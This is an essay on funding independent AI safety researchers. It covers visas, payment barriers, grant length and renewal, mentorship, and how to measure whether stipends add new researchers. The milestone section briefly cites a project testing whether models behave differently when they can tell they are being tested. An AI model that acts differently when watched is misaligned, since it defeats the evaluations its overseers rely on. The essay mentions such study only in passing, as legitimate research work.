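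In the US, an H-1B work visa requires an employer's petition. The J-1 exchange visa requires a sponsor approved by the State Department, and even the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, requires an American employer or agent to apply. Visitors can attend meetings and conferences but can't take a job. Britain's Skilled Worker visa also requires a licensed employer. Its Global Talent visa suits independent researchers better because it doesn't tie them to a job, but most applicants first need an endorsement of their record, which a newcomer with no publications will find hard to get.

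A fiscal sponsor that employs the researcher may be able to support a work visa, but it has to meet the government's conditions and be willing to do the paperwork. Before giving up a flat, fellowship applicants should ask which visa the programme expects them to use, who sponsors it and whether it allows the planned work. If the answers are unclear, working remotely from a country where the person already has the right to work is usually much simpler.

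### Countries that are hard to pay

Coefficient Giving accepts career-transition applications from any country, but a bank or a government may still block a payment to someone who stays in their home country. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka writes that in his experience it is "approximately impossible" to send money to Russia or India, so applicants there probably can't get a grant through the platform. Recipients in other countries outside the US may wait longer for their money.

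India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act restricts foreign donations. An Indian commenter on the announcement argued that the law does not cover payments for services in the ordinary course of business. If so, the LLC could buy research from someone who already does paid work for foreign clients. Habryka replied that most of his experience was with grants, that paying for services might be much easier and that he would look into it.

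Paying by contract instead of by grant seems promising for an established freelancer who tests AI models for clients abroad. It is much less promising for a student who has never sold any research and wants six months to read. That student would need advice from an Indian lawyer first, because a contract that is really a grant could cause trouble for both the student and the funder.

### Legal friction at the Long-Term Future Fund

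CEA, the LTFF's host charity, could easily accommodate most of the fund's grants. But in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh writes that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex or risky for CEA's reputation. His examples of complex grants are grants to individuals, for-profit companies, and work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy.

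These grants took a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh gradually found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He doesn't say how many projects this affected. They would be hard to count, because a manager who knows that a grant will be difficult may never encourage the person to apply, leaving no rejection to record.

Parikh nevertheless calls this "a reasonable trade for CEA to make", though he didn't want to make it himself. CEA had good reason to be cautious, because it runs other projects and one badly handled grant could harm all of them. Its trustees had to consider that risk as well as the promising projects that would go unfunded, which are what a fund manager sees. Parikh thought the other LTFF managers shared his preferences, and some of them now make grants through Lightcone Commons, where the LLC can handle recipients that a charity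 would find difficult.

The Transformative AI Fund also belongs to CEA. Parikh says unusual grants remain within its scope, and CEA and EA Funds are working on ways to process them more easily. Until the fund shows it can process them quickly, a researcher with a for-profit company or a project close to lobbying should ask at the start whether CEA can legally pay for the work.

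## Supervising researchers and renewing their grants

An independent researcher usually has no manager to notice when the work is going badly. The funder can find someone to do this or leave the researcher alone until the final report is due. People in the field disagree about how much supervision these researchers need, and some think very few people should work independently for long.

### The case for working alone

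John Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant for alignment research about a year later. He later earned about $90,000 a year while setting his own agenda. He recommends independent research to people like him because he thinks the field lacks both the answers and the right way to frame the questions. Organisations mostly hire people to work on an existing agenda, and Wentworth is fairly sure that the existing approaches aren't enough. He argues that someone who answers to no senior researcher can start from a different picture of the problem and bring tools from another subject. He drew his own tools from several fields, including economics, systems biology and statistical mechanics.

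Wentworth expects independent researchers to write a great deal in public about what they are doing and why. Nobody else shares their way of seeing the problem, so they need to explain it to get funding and useful criticism. He thinks the most common mistake among newcomers is to have no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are, or how their own project would help to remove them.

Another researcher argued to the LTFF's managers that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors either. But these founders are only the people who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others worked alone, got nowhere and gave up.

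### The case against

Marius Hobbhahn was cautious about independent research even while he was doing it. In *Some advice on independent research*, he described an apparent paradox: people who can choose a good problem, plan the work and correct their own mistakes can often get a job at an existing institution, while those who can't yet do this are unlikely to produce good research alone. He still thought independence made sense in several cases, such as a side project during a doctorate, a gap between jobs, or an agenda that no organisation was pursuing, as with Wentworth.

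He became more critical of independent research after founding Apollo Research, calling it a temporary solution for a small group of people, and an unstable one that selects for those who can bear the risk. He argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career will give up a salary for a grant that may not be renewed. In his experience, women were also less willing than men to do it, though he stressed that this was only anecdotal. He wanted funders to pay for more organisations instead, and admitted that he was biased because he had just started one.

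Hobbhahn and Wentworth both think that somebody with a new and plausible agenda should be able to pursue it. They mainly disagree about how many people have one. Hobbhahn thinks few do, and he expects those few to eventually mentor others, as Wentworth did at MATS.

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, is more worried about what happens to talented beginners. Someone had suggested giving young researchers stipends for one to three years, no questions asked. Kidd doubted that this was a good use of money, even if he had far more to give away, unless the researchers also had mentors, useful feedback and, where necessary, access to the most advanced models. He compared the idea to funding more exploratory doctorates. Critics replied that most supervisors would push a doctoral student towards publishable papers and away from the hardest problems. That objection is reasonable for a supervisor who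 controls a degree, but weaker for a mentor who only reads drafts and asks questions.

LTFF managers also disagreed with one another about independent research. Adam Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone and wanted applicants to show that no organisation would be a good home for them. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside institutions, especially universities. A reader objected to Gleave's test, arguing that entry-level jobs in AI safety are so competitive that a rejection proves little, and Asya Bergal agreed.

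### What MATS heard from employers

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote the report, with guidance from Kidd. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so many organisations hire only people who need little supervision.

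Employers who most need to avoid a bad hire want to hear from somebody who has worked directly with the candidate and whose standards they know. They trust that person's judgment more than interviews, credentials or even publications. Some also said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

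These findings mostly support Hobbhahn and Kidd. A researcher who spends a year alone may learn to work without supervision, which employers want, but will finish with nobody who can vouch for that ability. The findings also give Wentworth some support, because most of the technical organisations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

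MATS has an interest in these conclusions because it supplies mentors, references and an extended assessment of each candidate, and it ended the report with an appeal for donations. Teichman described the results as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. A greater limitation is that the interviewees were employers, who know whom they want to hire but have little reason to know whether people outside organisations are making discoveries, so the interviews are much better evidence about careers than about research.

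*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also found that senior researchers were scarce. It relied partly on the MATS interviews, so it is not fully independent evidence. It forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If each mentor took five fellows a year, the programmes would need 400 to 500 mentors. A funder who requires an experienced AI safety mentor for every stipend will compete with these programmes for mentors and will probably have to turn away good applicants.

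### Finding a mentor

A newcomer can often manage with a less eminent mentor. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* accepts the case for mentorship but notes that there aren't enough AI safety mentors for everyone. It recommends little-known academics in roughly the right area or, failing that, somebody from another field who can help with strategy. A statistician who has never worked on AI safety can still judge whether an experiment has enough data to support its conclusion. The essay also suggests emailing researchers whose papers the project builds on.

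The funder can also pay for the mentor's time. A one-hour call and half an hour of reading each week add up to 39 hours over six months. At $100 an hour, that would cost $3,900, or 13% of a $30,000 stipend. For a beginner, this is probably a better use of money than another month of living costs.

People who have never published may be better off in a team. *Do not try to write your first research publication* argues against writing a first paper alone and recommends part-time fellowships such as SPAR, where people write one together. A part-time programme also lets engineers keep their salary while they find out whether the work suits them. One successful independent researcher did something similar without a programme, treating alignment as a hobby alongside his job and children and leaving the job only when he had a grant. The LTFF had rejected him but told him what was missing, and another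 funder later saw the application and made an offer.

### Sharing an office

*My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months of work funded by the LTFF, the first spent at home and the second in a local effective altruism office. The researcher found the office helpful because colleagues made breaks more restful, gave quick feedback and listened to complaints when the work was stuck. The essay also warns that independent researchers have nobody to tell them whether they have done enough for the day, and that they may feel guilty about taking time off.

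London has one such office, LISA. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues claimed, without giving figures, that researchers are less productive alone. They wanted support to go mainly to people who already had mentors or collaborators, or an exceptional record. Hobbhahn was on LISA's advisory board and Kidd was on its founding team. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Kidd and Gleave as trustees. Hobbhahn, Kidd and Gleave are all prominent sceptics of working alone. They may well have helped LISA because they already held this view, but their shared ties to it mean that their opinions are not independent evidence.

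Individuals should check what kind of membership LISA is offering. At its launch, LISA charged long-term residents different rates depending on their circumstances. According to LISA's *Membership overview*, individuals can now become visiting members, a scheme for people who mainly work elsewhere and come in occasionally. Visiting members may use the communal areas and book a desk, while organisations can reserve fixed desks and private offices. LISA can withdraw any membership at its discretion, so a funder who pays somebody to move to London for the office should get the arrangement in writing first.

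Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* in Berkeley offers three to six months of office space, housing, travel and weekday meals. Fellows must already work full-time on AI safety and should come in at least three days a week on average, but no activities are compulsory. The fellowship normally pays no stipend, so an independent researcher could use it to supplement a grant from elsewhere. It is a good place to find collaborators, but nobody can stay for more than six months in any two years.

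*AI Safety Research Accelerator* advertised a one-week Cambridge programme in 2026 for people starting independent projects. It offered help finding collaborators, a route to funding and fiscal sponsorship, and also considered participants for residencies of three to 12 months. This would suit someone who has an idea but no colleagues, provided they then get funding.

### Reports and milestones

Beginners need feedback far more often than funders need updates. Pivotal fellows meet weekly with their mentor and get weekly support from a research manager, who helps with planning and obstacles. LISA planned a meeting every two weeks for its own research fellows, with a progress report every three months. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship for doctoral students working on AI safety has asked for a report of only about one page a year, but those students also have a university supervisor.

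A funder with several independent researchers could ask each to see a mentor every week or two and send the funder a one-page report every three months. The mentor should not decide on the renewal, because a researcher who thinks that admitting a problem may end their funding will hide problems until it is too late to fix them. Monthly reports to the funder make sense when a project is expensive or could do harm. For a single person reading and running small experiments, they mostly create work for the researcher and the funder.

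Milestones are useful if the researcher can reach them even when the idea fails. For example, the programmer studying whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested could run the test on one small model and write a page about it by the end of the second month. By the end of the fourth, they could decide whether to continue or change the method, and give reasons. At the end, they would publish the result even if they had found no difference. Hobbhahn recommends committing to this kind of publication from the start. A milestone such as "show that models behave differently" would reward the programmer for finding the effect even if it doesn't exist.

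Theoretical work is harder to plan. Wentworth's approach would make little sense if researchers had to promise months in advance which idea would work. But they can still write down what they tried, why it failed and what they now think the main obstacle is. Wentworth regards such writing as a central part of the job.

### How long a grant should last

Short grants limit how much a funder can lose on a bad choice, but they also make researchers spend research time on applications. Wentworth needed about a day to write an application. Most people will need longer, because they have to finish something they can show, contact referees, apply to several funders in case one says no, and perhaps apply for jobs.

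Researchers also have to apply for renewal early. The LTFF took 54 days on average to reply, so a researcher with a six-month grant from a similar funder would have to apply after about four months to avoid a gap in funding. The funder would then judge the researcher on little more than the three months that MATS's interviewees often found too short. Two years of work on six-month grants would require three renewals, and a researcher with an 80% chance of getting each one would have about a 50% chance of getting all three.

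Suppose a funder supports ten researchers at $5,000 a month each. After a fair trial, it would want to continue with six of them and stop funding the other four. Each application round takes three weeks of a researcher's time. The funder can choose between three arrangements:

- Four six-month grants in a row, with a fresh application for each.
- A two-year grant with no review.
- A two-year grant with one review after nine months, which takes the researcher a week. If the funder decides to stop, it gives three months' notice and keeps paying until the end of the first year.

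| | Six-month grants | Two years, no review | Two years, one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers who continue for two years | $720,000 | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Four researchers who don't work out | $120,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | $840,000 | $1,200,000 | $960,000 |
| Weeks each of the six spends on applications and reviews | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Work the funder sees before it can stop | About four months | None | Nine months |

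The six-month grants are the cheapest, but the six good researchers each lose 12 of their 104 weeks to applications, including a final round for whatever they do next. The two-year grant with a review costs $120,000 more but saves those six a total of 48 weeks for research, worth about $55,000 at their rate of pay. The other $65,000 pays for a better-informed decision and three months' notice for the four who have to leave.

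The calculation also assumes that the funder never makes a mistake. If a hurried decision after four months wrongly ended one good researcher's grant, the fund would lose 18 months of that person's work. A funder who can't judge early progress well therefore has more reason to choose the longer grant.

Six months is still a sensible start for an unknown applicant. Gleave argued that the LTFF could take risks on people because it could decline to renew their grants, while employers find it much harder to fire someone. He said the fund set a higher bar for renewals and didn't expect to renew most grants, since many paid for a career change or a single project. If a funder agrees in advance to pay for one more month while it decides on renewal, it can see all six months of work first. The extra month would cost $5,000 here. Researchers who do well could then move to a two-year grant.

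Small funds often can't afford two-year grants. Seven of them at $60,000 a year would cost $840,000, nearly all of the Transformative AI Fund's seed grant of roughly $900,000 from the LTFF. After FTX's collapse, a funder shouldn't promise a second year unless it has the cash. If it doesn't, it can offer 12 months and decide on renewal by the end of the ninth month.

### Recognising failure

Hobbhahn described how a typical disappointing grant goes. The researcher makes some early progress, then hits a problem that is bigger than it looked. They narrow the project, find that the smaller version is still too ambitious, and pick out one small question. By then the money is nearly gone, so they publish something unfinished, get a few kind comments and move on, dissatisfied. A funder can easily miss this kind of failure because nobody has been lazy or dishonest.

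The earliest sign of trouble is usually that the researcher has written nothing. Results may take a long time, especially in theoretical work, but the researcher should have notes early on. If there is nothing to read after three months, the funder should ask for a rough page within a week and arrange a call. The researcher may be ill or stuck, or may be holding back good work because it isn't perfect.

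A change of research question is harder to interpret. Bryce Cai dropped his original plan for a better opportunity, and that turned out well. The researcher on the two-month LTFF trial deliberately spent a week or two on each problem to see what suited them. But in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), a former researcher who had spent four years trying to enter the field regretted jumping between areas and starting from scratch each time, instead of building up experience and contacts in one. To tell exploration from drift, a funder can ask what the researcher learned from the last question and why the new one is better. If the only answer is that the old one got difficult, a mentor should help the researcher choose one question and stay with it for a while.

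Isolation often makes the other two problems worse. The EA Forum's *Independent research* page quotes an LTFF report in which Daniel Eth warned that long-term independent research can lose touch with what the field needs, and that the researcher may get too little feedback to improve. A funder can check by asking who outside the fund has read the work in the past three months and what they criticised. If nobody has, an introduction or a month in a shared office may help more than a stricter reporting schedule.

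### Ending a grant

Rejection can leave a researcher with no income at short notice. The researcher on the two-month trial applied for a Lightspeed grant after the first month, didn't get it, and signed up to deliver food while looking for other money. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a researcher who had nine months' funding over a year before two funds turned down applications for more. The researcher saw no other promising source of funding and left the field. The funders may have been right to reject the applications in both cases, but funders can make such endings less abrupt.

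A funder should tell grantees early whether it expects to renew their grants. If a renewal looks unlikely, the researcher should hear this about three months before the money runs out, along with the main reason. That gives them time to look for a job or another funder. A vague, encouraging message is worse than a clear no, because the researcher may wait instead of looking.

The funder can also set aside a month's exit money for each person from the start. If it declines to renew four of the ten six-month grants, the payments add $20,000, or about 7%, to the $300,000 cost of the first round. A charity can pay for a specific task in that month, such as writing up negative results and organizing the code, so that the payment still serves its charitable purpose. The write-up may help other researchers avoid repeating the failed experiment.

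A good reference may be worth more to a researcher than the money. MATS's interviewees wanted mentors to assess a researcher's speed, communication, independence and judgement about what to work on, because they learned little from general praise. The mentor should write the reference, since the funder has probably seen only a few reports. If the project failed, the mentor can honestly say so and explain that the researcher ran careful experiments and stopped at the right time, which many employers would like to know.

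Applicants deserve clear news too. When the LTFF closed, Caleb Parikh promised in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that people with live applications would get an answer either way, and that the managers would tell applicants whenever they passed an application to another fund. A fund that closes should be as clear with the people already living on its grants, starting with whether it will still pay their remaining instalments.

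Funders should treat fraud differently from failure. If a researcher has invented data or spent the money on something else, the funder should stop paying at once and try to recover what it can. The grant agreement should include these terms, along with a clause that an honest negative result will never count as a breach.

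## Judging whether the money brings in new researchers

A funder can usually find out what became of the people it supported, but the case for stipends depends on what they would have done without the money, which is much harder to establish. Supporters claim that stipends widen the talent pool, which can mean that more people enter AI safety, that different people do, or that the same people enter sooner. A chemist who would otherwise have stayed in industry is an extra researcher. A parent who gets a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with richer relatives changes who is in the field, but not its size. Bryce Cai estimates that he entered the field several months sooner than he otherwise would have.

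Even for one person, it can be hard to tell whether a grant made the difference. Marius Hobbhahn told Asya Bergal (2026), for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, that his early grants left him with "no excuse anymore". He had worried about whether the work was financially responsible and how it would affect his career. He was also encouraged that somebody thought he was good enough to bet money on. He doesn't claim that he would have stayed away without the grants. If much of their effect was encouragement, a smaller sum might have worked nearly as well for somebody with savings.

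### What an added researcher costs

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $40,000, and 40 of the recipients are still in the field two years later. The funder has spent $4 million, or $100,000 for each person who stayed. That is the cost of adding a researcher only if none of the 40 would be working in the field without a grant.

| What would have happened to the 40 without the grants | What the $4 million added | Cost |
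|---|---|---|
| None would have come | 40 researchers | $100,000 each |
| A quarter would not have come | 10 researchers | $400,000 each |
| All would have come, but six months later | 20 years of work | $200,000 a year |
| All would have come at the same time | Nothing | No meaningful figure |

Ten added researchers who each stay for five years do 50 years of work, at $80,000 per year of work. On these assumptions, bringing in a few new people is much better value than speeding up many who were already coming. The comparison changes if the next few years matter far more than later ones, as many people in the field believe. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half of those who start in the next year will always lag behind AI systems at research. Bergal replied that many newcomers do useful work within a year. If the commenter is right, a funder cannot count on five useful years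 from a new researcher.

These costs exclude salaries after the grant, which somebody has to pay. But the recipients may have done valuable research during the grant. If the funder values that research at $2 million, only the other $2 million is a recruitment cost, and every figure in the table halves.

The calculation can't account for differences in how valuable each researcher is. A grant that replaces a recent graduate with an experienced security engineer doesn't increase the number of researchers, but it may be one of the best grants the funder makes.

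New arrivals can also displace others. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that placing someone in a job adds to the field only if that person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the job. If equally good candidates would have filled half of the ten added researchers' jobs, the cost rises from $400,000 to $800,000 per researcher. Displacement is a serious concern with junior researchers because many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so someone else could often take the place. But the same review also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that their staff don't see all those applicants as interchangeable.

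The worry is weaker for founders, because they create jobs. MATS says 10% of its alumni from before 2025 co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active. Hobbhahn says his company, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS. One such founder could justify a whole cohort's stipends, which an average cost per researcher does not show.

### What people in the field remember

In 2023 Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, where Bergal now works, asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers. The respondents were working to reduce global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. They included staff of AI companies and non-profits, and promising people early in their careers. They had no list to choose from, and the team sorted their answers afterwards. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her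 team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| FTX Future Fund | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Direct stipends barely appear in the published list of influences. It has no category for them and does not include the LTFF, though it includes influences with as few as five mentions. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund have 21 mentions between them. Even if these came from 21 different people and all referred to personal grants, that would be about 6% of respondents.

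Stipends could still be useful despite this. A student group may give somebody the idea of working on AI safety, and a stipend may later let them act on it. People probably remember the idea better than the money. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* likewise says that a grant pays for a mid-career professional's move, but "something else has to spark it". The figure for MATS may be low partly because its first programme ran in the winter of 2021–22, while the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022.

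Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of programmes that Coefficient Giving funds. Both problems probably inflate the 60% figure.

The main problem is that the team asked people who had stayed or seemed likely to, and a better sample of those people would not solve it. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who stayed in AI safety had attended a funded workshop, and so had 60 of 100 people who looked into the field and then left. Half of those who attended stayed, and so did half of those who didn't attend, so there is no sign that the workshop made a difference. But a survey of the 100 who stayed would find that most had attended, and many of them would sincerely call it important.

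The nine career stories Bergal collected have the same limitation, and she says she picked them to some extent. They still help show how people enter the field. Most describe friends, student groups, workshops or a conversation with somebody already working on AI safety. Only Hobbhahn lists personal grants among his most important influences. Another contributor, Julian Hazell, credits a career grant and a fellowship with making him useful much faster, but he thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway.

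### What became of the fellows

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them replied, a response rate of 46%. MATS reports that 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%, or about 56 people. The response rate alone leaves a wide range for the true share, which is very likely between about 36%, if no non-respondents were in the field, and about 90%, if all of them were.

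MATS also asked about counterfactual effects, and 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is much weaker than "probably", so it would help to know how many gave each answer. Another 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. These answers concern only publications, and someone who would have published nothing that year without MATS might still have become a safety researcher.

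When MATS asked alumni about the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, 30% said they would have attended without it. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that MATS may mainly be selecting people who would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but a fellow who would have come unpaid may still have gained a great deal from the mentor, so the 30% is better evidence about the stipend than about the programme. The stipend made no difference to whether those people attended, and some of the others might have come for half the money. The survey also missed anyone who never applied because the stipend was too low.

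A fellowship's results are therefore weak evidence of what a stipend achieves on its own. A researcher who gets the same money but works alone at home lacks the peers and mentors that fellows have. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An analysis of that survey covers 106 people from more recent cohorts. About 64% reported a publication since the programme, and about 46% further funding. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The stipend isn't among the listed answers. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound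 on MATS's impact.

The employment figures from that survey are hard to use. According to the table, about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), so the categories must overlap a great deal. The written summary instead puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more. A funder should not base a cost estimate on these numbers until someone clarifies the categories.

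Researchers counted as still in the field may be living on another grant. When MATS followed up fellows from the extension phase that ended in 2024, it found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But 33% were doing independent research, only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had found no employment. In the earlier survey, one alumnus who had applied for AI safety jobs for years found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. A funder that counts who remains after two years should record salaried researchers separately from those who still depend on stipends, especially its own.

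### The missing comparison

Programmes often advertise figures that are higher or vaguer than those in the MATS surveys. MATS itself says that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security. According to Thomas-Walters, LASR Labs gives a figure of 90% in its recruitment posts, and BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. She could not find how BlueDot defines such a role, how many graduates it counted or how it calculated the figure. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautiously cites another estimate of around 80% for several fellowships combined.

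Thomas-Walters, who evaluates programmes professionally and is new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, Astra, LASR and BlueDot. She used AI to find their published results and checked each figure against the live page. No programme had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had stated before a cohort began which outcomes it would measure.

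Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately chooses the strongest applicants, many of whom would have entered the field eventually. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the investigations. This is a reasonable defence of MATS's aims, but it also means that MATS should mostly claim added months, as in the third row of the first table, and those can be measured. Another programme, ML4Good, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. Its staff said they would try to add a comparison group for the next cohort.

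### A published cost per researcher

AI Safety Camp, which groups newcomers into part-time research teams, has published an outside study of its effects. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traces the careers of 101 people from three virtual camps. Of these, 21 published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

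That is 7.9%, and the assessment uses a range of 5% to 10% for the share of participants who become new researchers. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. The middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000.

Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies. Four people said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6%. At that rate, the same budgets would mean a cost of about $37,500 to $187,500 per new researcher.

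Arb had no comparison group, so its figure of eight career changes is a judgement about what would have happened without the camp. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, acknowledge that people who sign up are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed the camp. Arb also had a conflict of interest, because the camp's organisers commissioned the work and, as Holton and Yagudin disclosed, Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. One director, Gavin Leech, is also the assessment's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp. However, Arb published its least flattering figures along with the others, so readers can redo the calculation.

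For comparison, Arb estimated from the LTFF's database that a year of upskilling, or training for AI safety research, cost $53,000 per person. Even if every one of those grants had produced a researcher who would not otherwise have come, the camp would cost about the same or less per added researcher. If only one in ten grants added a researcher, as in the invented example above, the grants would cost $530,000 per added researcher.

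A short fellowship can be as expensive. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* put the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort at $20,000 to $25,000. That figure is out of date, since a technical fellow's stipend and full compute budget come to $67,200 before housing at winter 2027 rates. If one fellow in ten would not otherwise have entered the field, each new researcher would cost $672,000, though MATS would also have paid for ten people's research.

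Part-time programmes look much cheaper partly because participants pay their own living costs. They also tend to reach people earlier, and somebody else may later have to pay for a master's degree or six months of full-time study. For this reason, Holton and Yagudin see the two kinds of support as complements. A funder can use a cheap course or camp to find interested people, then offer stipends to those who need one to continue.

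### Comparing people on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters suggests a way to get better evidence without denying anyone a place. Many programmes score their applicants, and those just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it. A programme can therefore estimate the effect of a place by comparing the two groups 18 months later. The full method, called a regression discontinuity design, uses applicants' scores to estimate how much the outcome jumps at the cut-off.

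Researchers have used such comparisons elsewhere. Thomas-Walters points to work by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) on early-career research grants and by Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) on a start-up accelerator. In the effective altruism community, the closest example she found is Fodor and Tidmarsh's 2024 study of conference attendees. They compared how attendees and non-attendees changed over time, but did not use the conferences' admissions decisions.

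Suppose a programme gives $40,000 each to the 50 applicants just above its funding line, and 35 of them work in AI safety 18 months later. Of the 50 rejected applicants just below the line, 25 do too. The money therefore added only about ten people to the field, at a cost of $200,000 each. If the programme counted only its recipients, it could truthfully report that 70% of them stayed in the field, at about $57,000 each.

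The method requires people just below the line to be similar to those just above it. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, in which the two who later did best were initially rated only "somewhat above average" and "below average". This suggests that early scores are a poor guide to small differences between applicants, which supports the method's assumption. Someone who had assessed hundreds of applicants for ML4Good disagreed that the line is always arbitrary, because that programme sometimes admits only people above a fixed standard, but still expected the 15th and 16th candidates to be much alike.

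A bigger difficulty is the small number of people. With 30 on each side, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more, and with 200 it could detect differences of about 14 points. Most programmes are too small for this, so several would have to agree on what to measure and pool their data. They would also need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using the scores. Thomas-Walters recommends adding a consent tickbox to future application forms.

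Other programmes also complicate the comparison, because someone whom MATS narrowly rejects may get into Astra, and a rejected grant applicant may find another funder. If most of them do, MATS will appear to achieve little, even if the field would lose many people without any fellowships. Rejection may also discourage people who would have continued if they had never applied, which would make the grant look more effective than it is. A funder can check for both problems by recording whether rejected applicants found other support and whether they kept trying.

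The method also provides little information about the strongest applicants. The ML4Good assessor thinks that the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and they are far above the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. She may be right that they would enter the field anyway, but a good mentor could still greatly improve their work there. For a funder deciding whether to support 70 people instead of 60, the applicants near the cutoff are still the right ones to study.

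Some commenters wanted a lottery among the best applicants, which would give clearer evidence. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, that a weaker cohort would be a significant loss when time may be short, and that results take six to 18 months. These are good reasons for MATS to avoid a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up past applicants, which wouldn't change any cohort. A small funder could begin by looking up 20 people it nearly funded. Their average outcome would reveal little, but the funder might discover that most of them found other money within months.

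### Who gets the money

If stipends bring in different people, they should reach people the usual routes miss. Judging by Coefficient Giving's survey, those routes are largely effective altruism and student groups. Of the nine people Bergal discusses, three got to know others in AI safety as students at Harvard, and three more came through effective altruism groups at Cambridge, Oxford and the University of Queensland. Bergal thinks newcomers now more often hear about AI safety directly.

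Funders may reinforce this pattern when they select for commitment. Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in career-transition applicants who have already "deeply engaged" with global catastrophic risks or the long-term future. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* by MATS, in 2026 MATS asked applicants how long they had been involved with AI safety and scored how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference order. Such questions can identify people who will stay in the field, but people who have cared about the subject for years are also likely to enter it without a grant. Applicants whom fund managers already know also have an advantage.

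A high retention rate is a poor target for funders because it counts people who would have joined the field anyway. For example, one fund might support 100 committed people, of whom 80 stay in the field, including eight who would not have joined without the money. Another might support 100 people with little connection to AI safety, of whom only 30 stay, but 20 of them would not otherwise have joined. The second fund would have added two and a half times as many researchers despite its lower retention rate, though real funders don't know these numbers.

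Seniority matters because experienced people are scarce. In the 2024 MATS survey, the highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%. A doctorate is only a rough sign of experience, since some respondents without one may have worked for years as engineers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends seeking out experienced people instead of waiting for them to apply. One event it describes, Praxis, had no application process. The organisers looked for successful competitive debaters and introduced them to AI safety. People found this way are less likely to have already been heading into the field, although many will probably decide not to join.

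Where someone lives is the easiest barrier for a grant to lower, because the recipient can stay in their home country. Cecil Abungu is one of the career-transition grant recipients profiled by Coefficient Giving. His first grant, in early 2020, paid for a year in which he moved from constitutional law to AI governance research. A second supported his doctorate at Cambridge, and he says that without it he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his studies. He also works with a programme that trains AI governance researchers in Africa.

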